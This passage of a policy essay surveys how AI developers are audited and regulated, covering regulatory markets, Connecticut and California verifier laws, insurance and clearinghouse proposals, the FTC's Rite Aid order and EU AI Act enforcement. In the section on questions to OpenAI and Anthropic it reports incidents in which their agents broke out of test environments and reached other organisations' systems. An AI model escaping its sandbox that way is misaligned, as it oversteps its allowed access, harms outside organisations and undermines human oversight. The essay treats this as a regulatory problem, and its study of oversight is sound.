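The second deficit is democratic. The committees that write standards consist mostly of engineers from the companies that will adopt them, and the public often has to pay to read the results. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen AI standards. They accept that private standards can work well when everybody wants the same thing. In 1836, for example, a private institute in Philadelphia developed safety standards for steam boilers, and everyone wanted to prevent explosions. But people disagree about how much bias to tolerate in hiring software, or how much economic disruption to accept in return for efficiency. Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to make those choices.

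The diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy may only move the problem. A government that wants to set a precise outcome for, say, a model's ability to help with cyberattacks needs much of the technical knowledge it is said to lack. If it settles for "reasonably low", the private regulator has to decide what is reasonable, which is the kind of choice Hadfield and Clark don't want private bodies to make. The approach works best where officials can state and measure the goal without knowing how to reach it, as with fraudulent payments.

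### Why verifiers might compete on leniency

Competition is supposed to make private regulators cheaper and more inventive. It could also make them lenient, since a developer that has to buy oversight may choose the least demanding regulator.

Hadfield and Clark answer that the government, not the company, sets the goal and polices the private regulators. If the banks under one regulator let through too much fraud, that regulator fails its own audit and can lose its licence, however much its clients like it. In the original paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) name capture and collusion as risks and suggest that careful market design could address them. They draw warnings from the 2008 financial crisis, in which credit rating agencies played a part, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, both of which followed failures in systems that mixed public and private oversight.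 They are more encouraged by the private certification of medical devices and Britain's approved regulators for lawyers.

This answer depends on the government seeing the difference between a strict regulator and a lax one, which is hard when the outcome is a rare disaster. Suppose two private regulators each oversee three frontier developers for five years. The strict one's clients each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and the lax one's clients each have a 1% chance. If the risks are independent, there is about an 85% chance that none of the six causes a catastrophe in that time. Both regulators would then have perfect records, and the lax one would probably be cheaper. (The figures are invented, but more realistic ones are unlikely to help, because nobody knows the true risks.)

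A government could judge the private regulators on their methods instead, but it would then need experts who can tell a good test from a bad one.

Hadfield and Clark don't claim that regulatory markets suit every problem. Clark's employer would be a customer in such a market, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, though not a flaw in its argument.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut has come closest of any state to trying the idea. *Public Act No. 26-15* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) created a pilot that allowed the state's Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five IVOs, which could then verify the models of developers who volunteered. Before the pilot began, *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) replaced it with a new version that runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. According to an official summary (Connecticut General Assembly,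 2026), the new provisions are "substantially similar" to the old ones and keep the limit of five.

Each applicant has to list the risks it will check, propose what level of each is acceptable, and name its measures, target levels and sources of data. This reverses an important part of regulatory markets, because the private body drafts the outcome and the government approves it. The department keeps some control under the first act, since it signs a memorandum with each IVO that fixes the scope of the programme and minimum standards for verification. But a consumer protection agency may struggle to tell whether an applicant's target for a dangerous model is strict, and two IVOs could propose different targets for the same risk.

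The first act also set out how a developer can use verification in court. Suppose a chatbot's advice injures someone, who sues the developer. If an IVO has verified the model against that kind of harm, the developer can present the verification to the court, but not if the IVO only checked how the model protects personal data. Nor can the developer use it against the Attorney General or a state agency. A developer also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required. That last condition gives an IVO's findings some force that the Illinois auditor's recommendations lack.

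Under the same act, the Commissioner of Consumer Protection could suspend or revoke an IVO's approval. One ground was that a verified model had caused the harm the IVO claimed to prevent, because of a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. Another was that the verification process was ineffective or misleading, even if no one had been harmed. The IVO also needed a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new use.

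The first act required policies against conflicts of interest but didn't settle who pays the verifiers. Unless the state provides money, the developer will presumably pay.

### California's two laws

SB 813, California's bill on IVOs, became law in 2026, according to the legislature's records. The state Senate approved the final amendments 37 to 0 on 30 August, and Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September together with a companion, AB 1405. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed that year, but this is true only of the version its essay describes.

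The bill changed considerably over successive drafts, which are collected on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An early draft had the Attorney General designate private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators removed that presumption. A later draft created a state commission on AI standards and safety. According to a California Assembly analysis, the audits under a version with that commission included assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks of legal compliance. Legislators dropped the commission too.

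The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the job to the Government Operations Agency, a state department. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but an IVO can take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

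The legal benefit is now slight. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of it under one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause doesn't limit this to the defence, so an injured person might also cite an audit that had warned of the danger.

AB 1405 deals with auditors more generally. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit. Covered audits are those of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so an outside test like *Gender Shades* wouldn't need registration. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the law too broadly, as a ban on any unregistered AI audit.

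Getting on the register looks easy. An auditor submits its contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and an account of its procedures, and pays a fee. The agency doesn't have to test its competence first. The rules that apply afterwards are stricter, and in places clearer than Illinois's:

- Auditors can't audit controls they designed themselves, the conflict that worried Schellman's chief executive about the White House accord.
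- They can't assign anyone who had a material role in the audited work as the company's employee in the previous 12 months.
- Their reports must disclose what they couldn't examine.
- They must keep the supporting evidence for ten years.

Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on reports and independence instead. Members of the public can report misconduct, auditors can't punish employees who do so, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit. The enacted law forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job only during the audit, so an auditor can still hope to be hired soon after it ends.

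OpenAI and Anthropic supported both laws, according to MLex (2026). They gave up little by doing so, since neither law obliges them to be audited. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the laws, arguing that a California regime would further fragment AI rules while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). SB 813 partly addresses this concern by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable and to accept audits done for similar purposes elsewhere.

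Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor but has few rules for the auditors themselves. California now has such rules, but does not require developers to hire an auditor. A developer could meet the Illinois requirement by hiring a firm approved by California, though the Illinois act does not require that approval.

### The federal bill and Virginia's study

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would combine the two parts. Members of both parties introduced it in the House in July 2026. According to AI Frontiers, it would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. This is closer to Hadfield and Clark's model than either state's scheme, because developers couldn't opt out. Reporting to federal officials would also fix a weakness in Illinois's scheme, under which the state gets only a redacted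 copy of the audit report.

Virginia hasn't chosen a design yet. A 2026 law, HB 797, directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend legislation under which a state agency would license IVOs. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and testified on the California bills, expects legislators to consider a proposal in early 2027. That proposal would have to settle who pays the IVOs, how they could lose a licence and whether a verified developer gets any protection in court.

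| Scheme | Who approves verifiers, and who picks one | Who pays | Who can withdraw approval | What a verified developer gains in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets (proposal) | Government licenses; company picks | Company | Government | Meets a legal duty |
| Connecticut pilot (terms of the first act) | Consumer protection department approves up to five; developer picks | Not specified | Consumer protection commissioner | Evidence in some private lawsuits |
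| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Verifiers need a licence; developer picks | Developer | Presumably the licensing body | Meets a legal duty |
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency designates; developer picks | Developer may pay | Government Operations Agency | Audit is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors register; company picks | Company may pay | Government Operations Agency; accountancy board investigates accountants | None |

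### The developer as the paying customer

In every row of the table, the developer picks its own verifier. AI Frontiers calls this the key design flaw, because an IVO that depends on developers for income has a reason to keep its standards low. In Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, the auditors often falsely reported that plants met emissions limits.

The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. If six developers divided their business equally among three IVOs, an IVO that lost one client would lose half its income. California's ban on fees that depend on the result wouldn't stop an IVO from being lenient with a client to keep its contract. However, Connecticut's commissioner could remove an IVO whose checks were misleading.

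Critics have proposed three solutions: holding verifiers liable for their mistakes, preventing developers from choosing their own verifiers, and having the government do the most sensitive work.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead of a certificate from an IVO. Because an insurer would have to pay for the harm a model causes, it would have a reason to inspect the developer, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse to cover the worst risks. The developer could still choose its insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would lose money, whereas an IVO that misses a danger may lose only its reputation and its licence.

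An insurer has no incentive to prevent losses above the policy limit. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and its developer is insured for $1 billion. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's is $10 million. A safeguard that halves the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society and $5 million to the insurer. If it cost the developer $50 million, the insurer would have little reason to insist on it. Governments could demand larger policies, but no insurer could pay for the worst disasters people worry about.

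Insurers also price risks from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. They pay only when the developer is legally liable, so they would care less about harms that are hard to trace to one company. Insurance seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from the industry to finance them, and assign each audit. Its authors, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, compare this to the system for public companies, in which auditors accredited by an independent board check the accounts under government oversight. Their proposal is stricter, though, because public companies choose their own accounting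 firms.

Government institutes and academics also test AI models, so Garcia and Siegel Singh exaggerate when they claim that assurances about AI safety rely "entirely" on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies selected. But their remedy addresses the conflict of interest most directly, because an auditor that gets its work from the clearinghouse gains nothing by pleasing a developer. The Gujarat reform, which likewise assigned auditors and paid them centrally, gives the idea some support, although it also included re-checks.

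The clearinghouse's main weakness is that paying its fees is voluntary. The developers with the most to hide have the least reason to join, and a few large companies could threaten to leave if they disliked the audits. The clearinghouse would then depend on the industry much as a single IVO depends on its clients. A law could make the fees compulsory or require developers to join before selling to the government.

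Political pressure is another danger. Garcia and Siegel Singh warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have put new limits on the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and they see this as a reason to have private auditors do the technical work. But a federal body would still choose those auditors, and an administration that wanted a favourable report on one company could try to influence the choice.

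### Public auditors for the most sensitive work

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at who does the auditing in nine existing regimes, including aircraft certification, the cyber security of nuclear plants, medical software and companies' annual reports. They split each audit into designing it, collecting evidence and judging the evidence. Public bodies tended to do more of this work when

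- the auditor needed sensitive information,
- checking compliance was expensive,
- the risks were poorly understood, and
- outsiders could suffer serious harm.

In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only supervises the auditors. Public bodies did more where a few companies dominated the industry.

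Frontier AI meets all of these conditions in at least some audits. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms could do most black-box tests and audits of governance and security, under public oversight. Appointing these firms from a pool by expertise would also stop developers from choosing their own auditors. Public budgets and industry fees would pay for the system.

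This division makes sense for work that may need classified knowledge, such as testing whether a model can help design a pathogen. But the evidence for it is limited. Stein and colleagues studied who does the auditing, not whether the audits work, and they assume that a good system matches its auditors to the kind of risk. Governments may have taken over sensitive audits for reasons unrelated to quality. Aviation is their example of deep public involvement, and that involvement did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes.

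The practical weakness of public auditing is staffing. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees for AI audits, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. Governments would have to compete with developers to hire them, which brings back the technical deficit that led Hadfield and Clark to propose private regulators. However, a public body could start by auditing a few of the most dangerous abilities and leave the rest to auditors assigned by someone else.

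## Regulators that investigate and punish AI companies

Some regulators can investigate a developer without its agreement, whereas several of the verification schemes are voluntary. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, finished a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over face recognition in its shops. In 2026 the European Commission started using newer powers on OpenAI and Anthropic.

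### Face recognition at Rite Aid

Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to pick out possible shoplifters, according to *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023) by EPIC, an American privacy group. Two outside companies helped Rite Aid build a database of people it believed had committed or attempted crimes in its shops. The Record reports that the entries included pictures, names, years of birth and criminal background data. When the software matched a customer to an entry, staff were supposed to act on the match.

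The FTC's complaint alleged that Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers. In particular, the company

- did not assess whether the software was accurate or biased,
- filled the database with tens of thousands of images, many of them poor ones from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories, and
- did not properly train staff about the possibility of a false match.

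Progressive Grocer reports that Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches. Retail Dive reports that these affected people of colour more often, and EPIC adds that Rite Aid used the software disproportionately in areas where white people were not the largest group.

The training failure matters because most alerts can be wrong even when the software is fairly accurate, and an employee who doesn't know this may accuse innocent people. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers a day, one of whom is in the database, and the software wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will produce about ten false alerts for each correct one.

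No law set a maximum error rate for facial recognition software. The FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, as Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* explains. It could therefore act without waiting for legislators to agree on a technical standard, but a retailer can't tell from Section 5 how much testing is enough.

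The FTC can obtain evidence with civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas and can require documents, written answers and testimony. Outsiders could hardly have built the case against Rite Aid. A customer whom staff wrongly accused of theft might have guessed that software was involved, but couldn't have known where the software's pictures came from or what the company had told its employees.

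### What the order required

The FTC announced a settlement with Rite Aid on 19 December 2023 and filed it in a federal court in Pennsylvania. The company disputed the allegations about face recognition, and no court ruled on them. The main term was a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had gathered for the system and any algorithms built from them. Retail Dive notes that the settlement extended to the company's technology suppliers. If Rite Aid later used such systems for certain purposes, it would need a programme to monitor the risks, a notice to customers, and a schedule for deleting biometric information within five years.

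The settlement also required outside assessments, but these covered Rite Aid's information security programme, according to the FTC. An assessor could find that the company stored customers' data safely without checking whether the software recognised faces correctly. Rite Aid's chief executive had to certify each year that the company was following the order, which at least gives one person a reason to make sure it does.

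The ban was a real penalty because Rite Aid couldn't pay to avoid it, whereas a company can absorb a fine as a cost of business. But it was also mild, because the announced terms included no fine and Rite Aid had stopped using the software about three years earlier. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* records that the company had also filed for bankruptcy in October 2023.

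Rite Aid deployed the software but did not develop it, and the FTC did not sue the two outside companies. The Record describes them as unnamed, so another retailer considering the same supplier would have learned little from the case. New York City's hiring law has a similar gap because it places no duties on vendors. A case against one customer may still affect developers indirectly if other customers start asking for proof of accuracy before they buy. Such pressure is more likely to work for a specialised product than for a general-purpose model, because a shop can refuse to buy face recognition software but has little influence over how OpenAI trains a model.

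The FTC charged that Rite Aid had broken a 2010 data security order by failing to oversee its technology providers, according to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*. Section 5 also applies to developers, so the law didn't stop the FTC from targeting them in this case.

### The Commission's powers over AI models

The European Union's AI Act regulates developers directly. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office handles most of the enforcement. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

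| Power | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand technical documents, model reports and other evidence of compliance |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it |
| Request measures (Article 93) | Require the provider to comply or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine a provider (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

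The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3% of any larger turnover is more than €15 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for companies that withhold information or access. But the text of the article, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, sets the same 3% maximum for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers as for breaking the main rules. If the maximum for withholding information were lower, a company hiding a serious enough violation would do better to refuse the request and pay the smaller fine.

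The Commission's power to evaluate is the most unusual of the four. It can use this power when documents have not shown whether a company complies, or when its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code, access to the computers it runs on, and every level of access the company's own employees have. By contrast, METR got roughly employee-level access at Anthropic only because Anthropic offered it.

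The Commission can also order the company to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity. This prevents the company from seeing the tests and preparing its model for them, or learning which weakness the evaluators are pursuing.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. It can choose them through an open call or directly from the panel, which has 60 members. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the members include Miles Brundage, who proposed the four audit levels. The company can object to an expert, but the Commission makes the final decision.

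These powers fit the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite described. Before requesting measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and take no further action. Christoph also reports that companies that signed the EU's code of practice can expect more trust and fewer questions than companies that didn't.

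### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission soon had reason to use these powers, because both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their agents left test environments and reached other organisations' systems.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. It asked more than 30 providers how they protected their models from security threats, allowed independent testing and monitored models after release, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Because it asked so many providers, the office can compare their answers. If 25 companies describe similar protections for their test environments and one describes none, officials will know which company to examine more closely.

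By mid-October the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report this. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The office asked whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of. The Commission also wanted more information about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

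On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) says in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it was "currently assessing the replies received" from both companies. As of 6 December it had opened no formal proceedings, found no breach and fined nobody under these powers.

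After formal proceedings opened, several steps would remain before the Commission could fine the company. The Commission would have to send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages, plus evidence. The company could then ask to see the Commission's file. Its outside lawyers and technical experts could generally read the confidential documents, but its own staff could not.

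### Whether research is exempt

The companies' best legal argument may be that the AI Act doesn't cover what happened. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The incidents happened during testing. Andrš (2026) writes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI itself reported that an internal-only research model had the largest confirmed role in its incident.

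The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could therefore be treated as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Andrš also argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act.

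Lawyers have not settled the question. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around when a company puts something on the market. That makes it poorly suited to accidents in a laboratory. Herbosch (2026), a member of the Commission's scientific panel, takes a middle position in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, arguing that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not require companies to report future ones.

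The Commission's reading makes more sense as policy. Much of the danger from agents arises inside the company, where they have more access and fewer safeguards than the public product. If the duties began only at release, a company could avoid them by not releasing its most dangerous model. But judges may decide that the legislators wrote a narrower law.

Even if the Commission wins on this point, its most drastic measure, taking a model off the market, may not help much because it doesn't affect models that aren't on the market. A company can also say that it has shut down the model responsible and now uses another, as Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares. Pandit suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic kept the promises they made when they signed the code of practice, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. Regulators could also specify which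 remedies they might demand, including limits on internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

### State lawsuits against OpenAI

In the United States, state attorneys general have sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026, and eight more states filed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight coordinated their suits and share lawyers, but each filed in its own courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), nine state courts will therefore consider many of the same claims in parallel.

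The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

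Like the FTC, the states don't need a law about AI to investigate and punish AI companies, so they can act against harms that the frontier laws don't cover, such as chatbots that encourage delusions.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wanted policies for the whole industry and "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It has a point, since a lawsuit binds only the company a state sues, and elected officials may choose that company for political reasons. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. But a false claim about ChatGPT would still be false even if other chatbots were also unsafe.

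If the suits survive OpenAI's early objections, they will reach discovery, when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The states could then ask for internal test results, warnings from staff and records of who approved a release. So far, the complaints rely heavily on whistleblowers and OpenAI's own admissions. Discovery would let the states check whether those accounts are complete, and much of what they find could become public at a trial.

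Most such cases never get that far. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta agreed in 2026 to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. That is a serious penalty, but the public may never see the evidence when a company settles early.

### What compulsion adds

The case for adversarial regulation is that companies don't volunteer everything that matters. The AI Office's experience gives this some support, because OpenAI and Anthropic had a chance to satisfy it voluntarily and, in its judgement, didn't. Soares also reports that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report required by the AI Act on an earlier incident, in May. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was hiding anything, since it may have read the law differently. Unlike METR, a regulator can resolve such doubts because it can fine a company for an incomplete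 answer.

Penalties also make developers' answers more reliable. A developer that misleads the Commission risks a fine of 3% of its turnover, not just the embarrassment it would risk by misleading a voluntary evaluator. For the smallest company that Illinois will require to have an audit, 3% would be about $15 million, or 15 times the state's maximum fine for a first violation.

However, the Commission learned of these incidents because the companies disclosed them. Its powers have so far helped it follow up on known problems, but there is no public example of it using them to discover a new one. Its complaint and whistleblower tools might help, since they let people who work with AI companies report violations confidentially.

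### Delay

Adversarial procedures are slow. The FTC's order came three years after Rite Aid stopped using the software, and the European Commission took two years from opening its case against X to fining it. An AI developer may release several generations of models in that time, so the model under investigation may be obsolete before the regulator reaches a decision.

The AI Act's procedure partly deals with this. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. A slow case can still end in a fine, because the Commission has five years to impose one and each formal step restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. Neither rule does much to help people who are harmed before officials know about the problem.

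That last difficulty applies to most enforcement, which punishes breaches after they happen. Samuel Levine, who directed the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said Rite Aid's "reckless use" of the technology had left customers "facing humiliation and other harms", which the ban did not undo. Defenders can answer that punishing one company deters others. That is a reasonable answer for frequent, moderate harms such as false accusations of theft but a poor one for a catastrophe, so the duty to assess risks in advance matters more than the fine for failing to.

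### Defensive secrecy

Enforcement may also lead companies to say less about safety. The state complaints against OpenAI cite its own admissions about the agent incident, so companies' lawyers may advise executives to publish less about what went wrong. The states' deception claims also give companies a reason to avoid promising safety, because a company that never made such a promise is harder to sue for breaking it.

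Whether secrecy pays depends on the penalty and the chance of discovery. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a company €20 million in lawsuits. If it conceals the incident and someone finds out, it pays the €20 million plus a fine. With p as the chance of discovery, concealment is cheaper on average when:

p × (20 + fine) < 20

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine under the AI Act is €600 million. Concealment would then pay only if the chance of discovery were below about 3%. If the regulator in practice fined such a company €30 million, concealment would pay at any chance below 40%. (The lawsuit costs are invented, and the sum leaves out reputation.)

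A duty to report, with a large enough fine for silence, can outweigh the incentive to hide an incident, but only if the duty clearly covers that incident. If the research exemption means a company doesn't have to report an accident in testing, the company can avoid the risk of lawsuits by staying silent, without being fined. Regulators can also treat companies that report promptly more leniently than those that don't, as they would under the enforcement pyramid.

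### Expertise

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* notes that many regulators have never had to inspect an algorithm and lack the skills, the organisation and some of the legal powers to do it. More powers alone won't fix this, because a regulator can have the power to inspect a model without knowing what to look for. In Gujarat, for example, extra factory inspections achieved little when they were poorly targeted.

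The European Commission's AI Office is better equipped than most regulators. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, it has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. Most of that unit has a technical background. But the unit has to deal with more than 30 providers, and one leading developer can assign a larger team to answering it. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and adds that the pool of qualified independent evaluators is even smaller.

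The Commission can get expertise from its panel and the outside experts it appoints. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the office already has the legal powers and needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them. Better audits would also save officials work if the auditors reported to them, since 40 people can check a developer's evidence much faster than they can produce their own.
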